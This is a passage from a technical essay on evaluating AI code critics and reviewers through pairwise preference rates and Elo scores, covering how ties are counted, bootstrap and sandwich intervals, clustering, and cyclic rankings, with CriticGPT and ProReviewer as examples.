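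On the programs with inserted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, according to McAleese and colleagues. That is a lead of over 240 points. For Human Detected Bugs, the set of programs with naturally occurring bugs, they published three preference rates:

| Critics | Preference rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over humans | 62.8% | 91 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 90 |
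| Humans with CriticGPT over humans alone | 60.4% | 73 |

With the human score set to zero, CriticGPT scores 91, humans working with CriticGPT score 73, and ChatGPT scores 1. The table of published rates has no row for ChatGPT against humans, but these scores imply that raters would prefer ChatGPT's critiques 50.1% of the time. They also imply that raters would prefer CriticGPT's critiques to those of humans working with it about 52.5% of the time.

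On inserted bugs, by contrast, raters preferred ChatGPT's critiques to human ones. Both results could be right, because the detected bugs are easier for people to find.

Still, the implied tie is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Each published rate could easily be off by two or three percentage points, and the implied rate combines the errors of two of them. It also depends on one number being enough to describe each critic. CriticGPT might beat humans because it catches more bugs and beat ChatGPT because it invents fewer. In that case, the two results would be little help in predicting how raters choose between ChatGPT and humans.

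The three rates can't test that assumption either. Four critics have three independent gaps, so some set of scores will always reproduce three such rates exactly. A direct preference rate between ChatGPT and humans would test the assumption. OpenAI may well have the data to calculate one, because each rater saw four critiques of the same program at once.

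## How ties are counted

In the worked example with three critics, A won 55 of its 100 comparisons with B, lost 25 and tied 20. Counting each tie as half a win for each critic gave A a lead of 108 Elo points over B, based on this pair alone. Leaving the ties out would give a lead of 137 points.

### Where ties come from

In the CriticGPT procedure, a tie occurs when a rater gives two critiques of the same program the same score on an attribute; raters don't declare ties themselves. The critiques may be equally good, or the rater may think one is slightly more comprehensive and still give both a 5, because the scale has nothing between 5 and 6. The rater may also be unsure about both and give each a 4.

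The number of ties also depends on how raters use the scale. If they chose scores at random, one pair in seven would tie if they used all seven scores equally often, and half would tie if they used only 1 and 7 equally often. So ties are probably more common on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a critique catches the reference bug, than on overall quality, where raters are asked to score the critiques relative to one another.

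Two critiques can tie because they are equally good or equally bad. Chatbot Arena has one button for a tie and another for "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave people the same two options for comparing real and simulated questions from Supreme Court justices. CriticGPT's raters didn't need a separate button, because two scores of 1 and two scores of 7 look different in the data. But the preference rate counts both as half a win.

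### Four simple rules

The table applies CriticGPT's rule, half a win for each critic, and three others to A's results against B.

| Rule for the 20 ties | A's preference rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| A full win for each critic | 75 of 120, or 62.5% | 89 |
| Half a win for each critic | 65 of 100, or 65% | 108 |
| A coin toss | 65% on average | 108 on average |
| Dropped | 55 of 80, or 68.75% | 137 |

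Deciding ties by coin toss gives the same result on average as counting each tie as half a win, but adds noise. In about a quarter of attempts, A's lead would fall outside 92 to 123 points. Researchers would need 28% more comparisons to estimate A's preference rate as precisely as with half wins. McAleese and colleagues used coin tosses only for their figures on agreement between raters. There too, counting half an agreement whenever either rater had a tie would give the same average without the noise.

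Half wins pull critics together when ties are common. If $t$ is the share of comparisons that end in a tie and $w$ is the share of the remaining comparisons that a critic wins, its preference rate is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-t)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A tie rate of 20% therefore moves the preference rate a fifth of the way to 50%. The next table shows this effect for a critic that wins 70% of its untied comparisons.

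| Tie rate | Preference rate with half wins | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 147 |
| 20% | 66% | 115 |
| 40% | 62% | 85 |
| 60% | 58% | 56 |
| 80% | 54% | 28 |

Counting ties as half wins makes it hard to compare Elo gaps between attributes, because critics can differ substantially on an attribute and still have a small gap if they often tie. Suppose critic A catches the reference bug in 90% of programs and critic B in 80%, independently of each other, and raters always give a 7 for a catch and a 1 for a miss. The critics then tie 74% of the time, A wins 18% and B wins 8%. A leads by only 35 points, even though it misses half as many bugs as B. The same two critics could be much further apart on concision simply because raters give them identical scores less often.

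Without the ties, A's lead on catching the bug is 141 points. But dropping ties can also make a small difference look large. If A catches 99% of the bugs and B catches 98%, A leads by 122 points when ties are dropped and by 3 when they count as half wins. The larger number would mislead someone who wants to know how often the choice of critic will matter. It might still be more informative than the smaller one if every missed bug is a disaster, since A misses half as many bugs as B.

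### Models with a tie parameter

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, a win and a loss. Two older extensions add a tie as a third outcome, each with one extra parameter that applies to every pair.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge can't tell two competitors apart when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the critics' strengths, then

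$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \theta\pi_B}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_B}{\pi_B + \theta\pi_A},$$

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With $\theta = 1$ there are no ties, and a larger $\theta$ means a higher threshold, which equals $400\log_{10}\theta$ in Elo points. For A against B, the model fits the results exactly with $\theta = 1.57$, a threshold of 78 points, and gives A a lead of 113. This is halfway between the 35 points A would have if every tie were a loss and the 191 it would have if every tie were a win.

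Davidson (1970) instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}.$$

When two critics are equally strong, a tie is $\nu$ times as likely as a win for one particular critic. For A against B, $\nu = 20/\sqrt{55 \times 25} = 0.54$, so two equal critics would tie about 21% of the time. Newman writes $2\nu$ where this formula has $\nu$, so his parameter is half as large, about 0.27 here, and equals the odds of a tie between equal critics.

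Davidson's model gives A a lead of 137 points, the same as dropping the ties. The tie term is in the denominator of both critics' win probabilities, so it cancels from their ratio, and the ratio of strengths is 55 to 25. For a single pair, the number of ties affects only $\nu$.

The statistician H. A. David objected to this property. Edwards (2025) illustrates it with two matches in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, a study of chess results. In one, a player wins 48 games and loses 24. In the other, the player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, which is also 48 to 24 if draws count as half wins. Davidson's model gives the player a lead of 120 Elo points in the first match and 241 in the second. Edwards finds this undesirable because many draws suggest that two players are close in strength. He proposes estimating the strengths first and the tie parameter afterwards, so that the tie parameter can't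 influence the strength estimates. The result is consistent with counting draws as half wins.

With more than two critics, Davidson's model and dropping ties no longer agree exactly, though they stay close in the three-critic example:

| Treatment | A over B | B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Half wins | 103 | 66 |
| Dropped | 134 | 86 |
| Davidson's model | 132 | 85 |

Counting ties as half wins and dropping them can also produce different rankings. Suppose each pair of critics A, B and C is compared 100 times. A beats C 60 to 40 with no ties, B beats C 10 to 5 with 85 ties, and A and B tie every time. Counting ties as half wins puts A first. Dropping them puts B first, because B won two-thirds of its untied comparisons with C and A won only 60%. But B's score then depends on only 15 comparisons, and the 100 ties between A and B are ignored.

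Davidson's model would also put A first. As Edwards explains, it always ranks competitors by their wins plus half their ties when every pair meets equally often. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't always do so.

### Which treatment fits the data

In the largest comparison of tie treatments, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted 30 statistical models to 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, of which 20.4% were ties. They built new tie models because the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, with a single tie parameter for all 129 chatbots, had errors of more than 10% on ties.

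They addressed this by giving each chatbot several tie parameters of its own. In the Rao–Kupper version, ten per chatbot reduced the typical error in the number of ties per pair from 103.5 to 23.1 on the votes used for fitting, and from 67.4 to 32.1 on votes set aside for testing. Twenty per chatbot reduced the error on the fitted votes further, to 16.8, but the error on the test votes was 66.4, hardly better than with one parameter shared by all chatbots.

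A single tie parameter may also fail for critics, because two critics built on the same AI model often raise the same points and so would probably tie more often than two equally good critics that work differently. But most evaluations of critics have far too little data to estimate ten extra parameters per critic.

The order of the chatbots was nearly the same under all 30 models, including those that count a tie as half a win and those that drop ties. The rank correlation between any two of the 30 rankings was at least 0.96, so at least 98% of the pairs of chatbots kept their order. Rankings varied more near the bottom than at the top. The treatment of ties is therefore less of a concern when a study only identifies the best critic than when it reports how far ahead that critic is.

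Davidson's model did surprisingly badly in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022), which compared up to 16 machine-learning algorithms on as many as 132 data sets. There were no raters, and two algorithms tied on a data set when the difference in their accuracy was small compared with the noise. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, counting it as a full win for both, and dropping it all worked about equally well, and Wainer chose half wins arbitrarily. In the largest test, 92% of the observed results fell within the 90% ranges predicted by the half-win model, compared with 38% for Davidson's model.

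Wainer also reports that Davidson's model did several times worse on a general measure of fit, but that comparison is doubtful. Ameli and colleagues warn against comparing such measures between two-outcome and three-outcome models, since predicting ties as well is harder. The 38% is more worrying, though an error in the formula might explain it. Wainer labels Davidson's expression for the chance of a win as the chance of a win "given no tie", which would require the two sides' chances to add up to 100%, but they add up to less. If his program used the expression that way, it did not really test Davidson's model. In any case, the study gives no reason to prefer counting ties as half wins over dropping them.

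### Easy questions and obvious bugs

A tie may reflect the question more than the competitors. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this idea on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% were ties. For each of four rating systems, they went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They did this once with updates after ties and once without.

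Skipping the updates after ties improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and data set, even though ties were still among the results to be predicted. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. The gains were small. For example, on votes about AI search tools, the accuracy of chess-style Elo ratings rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the users' requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. Even in the tenth of votes where it was largest, ties were only 4–11% less likely than usual. They conclude that most ties are not evidence that two models are equally good.

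The result for easy requests supports this, but the result for ratings is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson's model, which assumes that ties are most likely between equals, predicts almost the same pattern. If equally strong models tie 35% of the time, it predicts that models 200 points apart will tie 31.5% of the time. So even if ties do depend on closeness in strength, the effect would be hard to see, and a single tie provides little information about the gap.

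Critics tie on that attribute when both catch an obvious bug, which is the equivalent of an easy request, or when both miss a very subtle one. Neither kind of tie shows whether they are equally good at finding bugs of moderate difficulty. OpenAI's contractors tried to insert bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, which probably meant fewer ties with both critics at 7 and more with both at 1.

Counting ties as half wins therefore makes the Elo gap depend on the choice of programs. If researchers added 100 programs with obvious bugs, and A and B tied on all of them, A's lead would fall from 108 points to 53. If ties were excluded, the lead would stay at 137. Half wins make sense if the programs are a fair sample of what the critics will review, because the easy ones belong in the average. If researchers picked the programs for their difficulty, that choice partly determines the tie rate,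 and the result without ties is easier to apply to other programs.

### Reporting ties

A study should report the tie rate for each attribute, and preferably how many ties were at 1, at 4 and at 7. Many ties at 4 on the question about fake problems would mean that raters often couldn't check the critics' claims. The study should also give Elo scores calculated both with ties counted as half wins and with ties left out, which takes a few minutes and requires no new data. For the most important pairs, it should report the numbers of wins, losses and ties so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

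McAleese and colleagues give no tie rates, so readers can't calculate CriticGPT's Elo lead without ties. If each tie counts as half a win, its 62.8% preference rate over human critics on naturally occurring bugs gives it a lead of 91 points. Goldberg and colleagues found a tie rate of 29% for overall scores of paper reviews. If the same share of CriticGPT's comparisons were ties, it won 68% of the rest, and its lead without ties would be 131 points.

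## Bootstrap intervals and what to resample

CriticGPT's lead of 91 Elo points over human critics comes from a limited number of comparisons, and other programs and raters would have produced a somewhat different lead. A bootstrap interval estimates how different, using only the data at hand:

1. Draw as many units as the study observed, at random and with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all.
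2. Fit the Elo scores to the drawn data.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and keep every set of scores.
4. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each critic's scores.

This bootstrap is nonparametric because it resamples the observed data. A parametric bootstrap would simulate new results from the fitted Bradley-Terry model.

In the running example, critic A won 55 comparisons with B, lost 25 and tied 20, for a lead of 108 points. Resampling those 100 comparisons gives a 95% interval of roughly 47 to 175 points. Narrowing the interval requires more comparisons, because drawing more resamples only makes its ends steadier.

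### Pairs or tasks

The first step does not define the unit to resample. The recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* resamples single comparisons. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) resamples whole test documents, keeping every method's scores for each document together, before refitting a Bradley-Terry model. The choice matters because the bootstrap works only if the units are independent.

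The six pairs in a CriticGPT task are not independent, because they come from four scores. If the four critics are equally good and there are no ties, all orders of their critiques are equally likely. Each critic then wins 0, 1, 2 or 3 of its comparisons with equal probability, and the variance of its wins is 1.25. Resampling single pairs treats a critic's three comparisons as independent coin tosses, which would have a variance of 0.75. The true variance is 1.67 times as large, so the interval should be 1.29 times as wide. The same factor applies to the Elo gap between two critics.

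The remedy is to resample whole tasks, keeping each task's six pairs together. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with resampling individual pairs. Four AI models each proposed an experiment for each of 200 small sets of research papers, and an AI judge compared the proposals for each set in pairs, 1,200 pairs in all. Resampling the sets instead of the pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider. That is close to the 29% from the calculation, even though the judge compared each pair separately. The ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples because the gaps between the models were large.

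McAleese and colleagues write only that their intervals come "from a nonparametric bootstrap". They don't name the unit.

### Programs and raters that recur

Tasks are not independent either if the same program or rater appears in many of them. A standard formula gives the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of comparisons in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between two comparisons from the same cluster. The table applies the formula to the six-pair case and to three made-up ones. The last column gives the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval that ignores the clustering.

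| Cluster | $m$ | $\rho$ | Variance | Correct width | Real coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic's comparisons in a four-critique task | 3 | 0.33 | × 1.67 | × 1.29 | 87% |
| Four raters judging the same two critiques and agreeing 65% of the time | 4 | 0.30 | × 1.90 | × 1.38 | 84% |
| One rater's 20 tasks | 20 | 0.05 | × 1.95 | × 1.40 | 84% |
| One rater's 100 tasks | 100 | 0.05 | × 5.95 | × 2.44 | 58% |

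The last row is the most worrying. A correlation of 0.05 could come from raters slightly preferring one critic's style. Nobody would notice it in a handful of tasks, but with 100 tasks per rater it makes the intervals far too narrow.

Clustering is also common in ordinary AI tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that accounting for it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and estimates how many questions are needed to separate each pair of neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking. In 99.9% of its resamples, five or six of the nine pairs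 needed more questions than the test contains.

A similar problem arises when researchers plant several errors in one piece of work. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the errors inserted into scientific papers were caught by AI reviewers. A reviewer that catches one error in a paper is more likely to catch the next, because both share the paper's subject and style. Nguyen and colleagues therefore resampled whole papers 5,000 times and recomputed the share of errors caught each time. The best reviewer caught 71.6%, with a 95% interval of 65.6% to 76.9%.

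If each rater has a separate set of programs, resampling raters with all their programs accounts for both kinds of clustering. Often, though, several raters see each program and each rater sees many programs. For this case, *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) proposes resampling raters and programs separately. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that if a resample contains a rater twice and a program three times, every score that rater gave on that program counts six times.

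According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such data. But resampling the factors separately usually makes intervals only slightly too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow. The method also extends to a third factor, which in studies of critics is the programmers who write the human critiques. If ten people wrote all of them, the human critics' score depends on those ten, however many tasks the raters complete.

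### CriticGPT's 69% intervals

McAleese and colleagues give 69% intervals for their preference rates on naturally occurring bugs. A 69% interval extends about one standard error on each side of the estimate, while a 95% interval extends 1.96. Multiplying the half-width of a 69% interval by 1.93 therefore gives the half-width of the 95% interval.

| Critics | Preference rate | Published 69% interval | 95% interval | Elo lead, 95% |
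|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over humans | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58.4–67.2% | 59 to 125 |
| Humans with CriticGPT over humans alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 55.8–65.0% | 40 to 108 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 56.7–68.7% | 47 to 137 |

A reader who mistakes the published 69% intervals for the usual 95% ones will think the rates are about twice as precise as they are. About 31% of such intervals miss the true value. If the errors were independent, all three intervals would contain their true values only a third of the time.

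Still, none of the 95% intervals includes 50%, and clustering would have to more than double their widths before any did. If each task had only one comparison between the two critics, resampling pairs and resampling tasks would give the same interval for these rates. Recurring raters are the bigger concern, because with a correlation of 0.05 between a rater's judgments, about 60 tasks per rater would double the widths. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that these raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques, though their preference doesn't establish whether those critiques contain more real faults.

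### Comparing two critics

Two critics' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the overlap check that many readers use is too strict. Suppose two scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 10 points. Their 95% intervals overlap unless the scores are at least 39 points apart. But the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$ points, so a gap of 28 is enough to show a difference.

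The test can fail much worse when the errors are related. In the earlier example, A and B had met 1,000 times, but each had met C, the anchor, only 20 times. With C fixed at zero, A and B each have an interval of about ±108 points. A 50-point lead for A would seem meaningless by those intervals, but the interval for the gap itself would be about 28 to 72 points.

To compare critics A and B, the bootstrap should be applied to the gap between their Elo scores. Each resample gives a difference, A's score minus B's, which doesn't depend on the anchor. The percentiles of these differences form the interval, and if it excludes zero, the data show a difference between the critics.

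Each critic's own interval depends on the anchor, which may be arbitrary. In a ranking of activities that Wu and colleagues analyse, the software fixed "Virtual Meeting" at zero because it came first in the data. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks AI agents at games, computes one shift from the original fit and applies it to all 500 resamples instead of re-anchoring each one.

Another remedy is to publish quasi standard errors, which *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) recommends when there is no natural reference. Each competitor gets one, chosen so that readers can combine any two as if they were independent. In an example from *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), the universities of St. Gallen and Milan have quasi standard errors of 0.030 and 0.031, so the difference between their estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.030^2 + 0.031^2} = 0.043$.

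CriticGPT alone scored 91, and programmers working with it scored 73. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −29 to 65. Both scores come from comparisons with the same human critics, which probably narrows the interval, but hardly enough to exclude zero, so these data don't show which of the two the raters preferred.

Testing many gaps creates false discoveries. Comparing every pair of four critics on six attributes takes 36 tests, and about two would be significant at the 5% level even if all the critics were equally good. Holm's method reduces this risk by comparing the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, stopping at the first $p$-value above its threshold. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied it to nine language models' published scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions, which also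 give 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Three is an upper limit, because a more sensitive test would have been possible with the models' answers to each question.

*Chatbot Arena* publishes intervals with and without such a correction. It sets a model's rank to one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. This is the overlap test again, but here its strictness is deliberate, because it makes it unlikely that any model is ranked lower than it should be.

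### How many comparisons are enough

If raters truly prefer critic A 55% of the time, how many independent comparisons does it take to tell this from 50%? With 384, the margin of error is five percentage points, so the interval excludes 50% only about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 780, from

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

| True preference rate | Elo lead | Independent comparisons needed |
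|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 |

Halving a preference rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. If raters prefer CriticGPT alone to programmers working with it at the implied rate of 52.5%, showing this would take about 3,100 direct comparisons. The published interval for CriticGPT against humans is as wide as one would expect from about 450 independent comparisons, or fewer if there were ties.

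When each task has four critiques, comparisons with the other two critics add some information about the gap between A and B. For four nearly equal critics, this means the study needs about 650 tasks instead of 780 single comparisons. Treating all six pairs as independent would give 390 tasks, which is too few. At the earlier made-up rate of 22 minutes per task, 650 tasks take about 240 hours.

### Sandwich errors

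A formula can replace the resampling. The textbook standard error for a Bradley-Terry fit assumes that the model is right and that all comparisons are independent. The "sandwich" estimator uses the actual errors in the data instead:

$$\hat V = H^{-1}\left(\sum_g u_g u_g^{\top}\right)H^{-1}$$

For each task $g$, $u_g$ lists every critic's observed wins minus its expected wins. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, with one critic's score fixed. When results within a task deviate from expectation in the same direction, the deviations add up before they are squared, which increases the sum over tasks and therefore the standard errors. Summing over raters instead of tasks accounts for raters' tastes.

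The sandwich estimator also handles ties correctly. For A's 65% preference rate against B, the textbook formula treats every comparison as a win or a loss and gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. The correct figure is 4.2, because ties count as half wins, which reduces the variance.

In simulations for *Chatbot Arena*, bootstrap and sandwich intervals often looked the same. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples and slightly narrower in large ones, so the site's team adopted them. By January 2024, 90,051 users had produced 243,329 conversations, but the sandwich formula sums over single votes, so it ignores any similarity between votes from the same person.

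*Adding Error Bars to Evals* says the bootstrap is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Elo scores probably meet that condition when the same raters and programs recur across comparisons. Refitting the scores of a handful of critics a thousand times takes little computer time, and resampling code is easier to check than a matrix formula.

### When the bootstrap breaks down

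Resampling raters gives intervals that are too narrow when there are very few raters. With three, the chance that a resample consists entirely of the rater least favourable to a critic is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest rater's average to the highest. Three randomly chosen raters all fall on the same side of the typical rater a quarter of the time, and the interval then misses the typical rater's average. *ProReviewer* (2026) had five experts compare reviews, and a rough calculation puts the real coverage with five raters at about 85%.

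*Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of how to steer language models, had only three groups of ten trials for each effect. Resampling individual trials gave intervals above zero for all six original effects, but resampling whole groups did so for only three. According to the study, the group intervals are too coarse for formal conclusions.

The bootstrap fails differently on a perfect record, because every resample is also perfect. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers make more comments on weaker papers. One system did so in every pair when human reviewers' scores defined the weaker paper, and its bootstrap interval was 100% to 100%. For ten wins out of ten, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which *evalci* also calculates, is 69% to 100%. Normal-curve formulas fail in such cases too, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for fewer than a few hundred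 data points.

Nearly perfect records also cause problems for the bootstrap. A critic that lost two of 20 comparisons has no losses in 12% of resamples, and in those its best-fitting score is infinite. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* discards resamples in which the fit does not converge. If the fit fails because a critic is unbeaten, discarding the resample removes that critic's highest scores and makes its upper limit too low. It is better to keep these resamples and report that the interval has no upper limit.

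### Errors that stay the same in every resample

The bootstrap measures how much results vary between samples like the one observed. In *DiRAFT* (2026), two people judged every pair of synthetic financial transcripts. The paper keeps both judgments of a pair together when resampling, and states that its intervals apply to those two people, not to annotators in general.

Resampling programs with inserted bugs likewise shows how much the scores would vary on other inserted bugs, but not how they would change on bugs that models make by accident. *Chatbot Arena* acknowledges that its users are probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, so its narrow intervals may not hold for other users. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, bootstrap and sandwich intervals are both valid for the best-fitting scores, but those scores may predict some pairs badly. If OpenAI trained CriticGPT only once, resampling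 its critiques would not show how good a second training run would be.

More data doesn't correct a bias that all raters share. In the trial by Goldberg and colleagues, padding raised the overall scores of paper reviews by about 100 Elo points. If raters favoured the wordier of two equally good critics to the same degree, they would prefer it 64% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%. The 95% interval would be about 55% to 73% after 100 comparisons and 63% to 65% after 10,000.

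## What a single ranking leaves out

An Elo ranking gives each critic one score per attribute. A recent comparison of AI paper reviewers shows how much that score can depend on the attribute and opponents chosen.

### Seven AI reviewers, four rankings

*ProReviewer* presents an AI system of the same name that reviews scientific papers. As it reads, it logs the paper's claims and what it finds when it checks them. Its makers compared its reviews with those of other AI systems on 50 papers, chosen at random from 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Five raters who had reviewed for leading AI conferences each made 150 comparisons, five for each of 30 papers.

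In each comparison, the rater saw the paper and two unsigned reviews in random order, and picked the better review or declared a tie on each of four attributes:

- actionability: whether the review tells the authors what to do
- grounding: whether its criticisms point to specific parts of the paper
- technical depth: whether it engages with the methods and explains why a problem matters
- verifiability: whether evidence or reasoning supports its claims

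The researchers told raters to ignore length and not to try to identify the systems. They counted ties as half wins, fitted a Bradley-Terry model for each attribute, and calculated 95% intervals from 2,000 bootstrap resamples.

| System | Actionability | Grounding | Technical depth | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 1127 | 1272 | 1208 | 1149 |
| TreeReview | 1015 | 1118 | 1010 | 1158 |
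| AI-Scientist-v2 | 964 | 1011 | 1032 | 1014 |
| ReviewRL | 998 | 1042 | 956 | 1003 |
| AgentReview | 971 | 945 | 982 | 952 |
| DeepReview | 1015 | 893 | 951 | 940 |
| CycleReviewer | 908 | 760 | 817 | 786 |

ProReviewer leads on three attributes and CycleReviewer is last on all four, but the order in between varies. DeepReview is tied with TreeReview for second on actionability, with a score of 1015, but second to last on grounding, with 893. According to the fit, raters would prefer DeepReview to AI-Scientist-v2 57% of the time for actionability but only 34% of the time for grounding. DeepReview's 51-point lead over AI-Scientist-v2 on actionability could be due to chance, but the 169-point swing from that lead to its deficit on grounding is much harder to attribute to chance.

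Averaging the four scores would hide differences between them. AgentReview averages 963 and DeepReview 950, so an author who wants concrete advice and goes by the average would pick AgentReview, even though it scores 44 points lower on actionability. A plain average also gives grounding the most influence, because grounding scores span 512 points and actionability scores only 219.

Noise in the raters' judgments may explain some of that difference in spread, since it brings Elo scores closer together. On the papers that all five raters judged, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.70 for grounding, 0.56 for technical depth, 0.55 for verifiability and 0.44 for actionability. These figures come from only about six papers, and agreement is lowest for verifiability when measured with Fleiss' kappa instead.

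### Two systems with a single opponent

The study began with five systems. Each paper had five comparisons, which paired each system with two others, and the pairings changed from paper to paper so that all ten possible pairs occurred. The researchers later added TreeReview and ReviewRL, using the same raters and papers, but compared them only with ProReviewer. The intervals around these two systems' Elo scores are 200 to 245 points wide, compared with 82 to 132 points for the original five.

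On grounding, TreeReview scores 107 points above AI-Scientist-v2, which implies that raters would prefer TreeReview's reviews 65% of the time. No rater compared the two. The 107 points are ProReviewer's lead over AI-Scientist-v2 (261) minus its lead over TreeReview (154). If TreeReview does unusually well against ProReviewer, that also raises its predicted win rate against every other system.

TreeReview's first place on verifiability is equally fragile. Raters preferred its review to ProReviewer's in 49.2% of comparisons and ProReviewer's in 46.5%. If ties count as half wins, that is a lead of 9 Elo points, exactly the gap between their scores of 1158 and 1149. The other comparisons don't affect this gap, because TreeReview was compared only with ProReviewer and so gets whatever score reproduces that one preference rate. The fit will therefore look perfect for TreeReview even if the model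 is wrong. Comparing TreeReview with two or three of the other systems would have tested the model.

### Critics that beat one another in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model assumes more than a consistent order. Ameli and colleagues define a weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity: if raters prefer A to B and B to C at least half the time, they must prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 65% and 60%, raters must prefer A to C at least 65% of the time under this condition, while the Bradley-Terry model requires exactly 73.6%.

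Suppose instead that critic A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 50% |
| B against C | 60% | 50% |
| C against A | 60% | 50% |

With three critics and 100 comparisons per pair, each critic wins 60 comparisons against one opponent and 40 against the other, for 100 wins in total. Equal Elo scores predict the same totals, so the fit rates all three critics as equal. The 95% interval for the gap between any two scores is about ±56 points. With 10,000 comparisons per pair and the same win rates, it would shrink to about ±6 but stay centred on zero, even though no pair is equally matched.

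Sensible raters can produce this result. For example, a third of the programs might have security bugs, a third arithmetic errors, and a third crashes. From best to worst, the critics might rank A, B, C on security bugs, B, C, A on arithmetic errors, and C, A, B on crashes. If the better critic in each pair wins 80% of the time, A beats B in 80%, 20% and 80% of cases on the three kinds of program, which averages 60%. B also beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

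*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that pooling several coherent orderings can also create cycles that look incoherent in AI models' own choices. The pairs within a single CriticGPT task can't form a cycle, but pooling tasks can still create one.

When results are cyclic, a critic's Elo score also depends on how often it meets each opponent. If A and B meet 900 times instead of 100, with the same 60% win rates, the fit puts A about 30 points above C and 59 above B. If B and C meet 900 times instead, B comes first. The fit corrects for uneven schedules only when one strength per critic describes the results well.

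Comparing every pair equally often avoids this distortion but doesn't make the model correct. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that, with win-loss data, even a balanced design does not guarantee that the fit cleanly recovers the part of the results due to differences in strength. It proposes adding a separate cyclic part to the model.

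### The mix of problems

Fitting scores separately for each of the three kinds of program would give three rankings, each with the best critic about 170 points ahead of the second and 340 ahead of the third. The pooled ranking depends on the mix of programs. If half the programs have security bugs and a quarter have each of the other faults, A leads B by 35 points and C by 70. If half have arithmetic errors instead, B leads. Researchers could therefore put any of the three critics first by changing which programs they include.

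Pooling all comparisons can also hide a critic's strength on one kind of bug. Suppose a critic wins 90% of its comparisons on programs with security bugs, which are a tenth of the total, and 45% on the rest. Its overall preference rate is 49.5%, so it looks average. On security bugs alone it leads by 382 Elo points, and a team that reviews login code should probably choose it.

In the CriticGPT results, model critiques led human ones by over 240 Elo points on inserted bugs, while CriticGPT led by only 91 on naturally occurring ones. A single score for both sets would depend on how many programs came from each, so it was sensible to score them separately.

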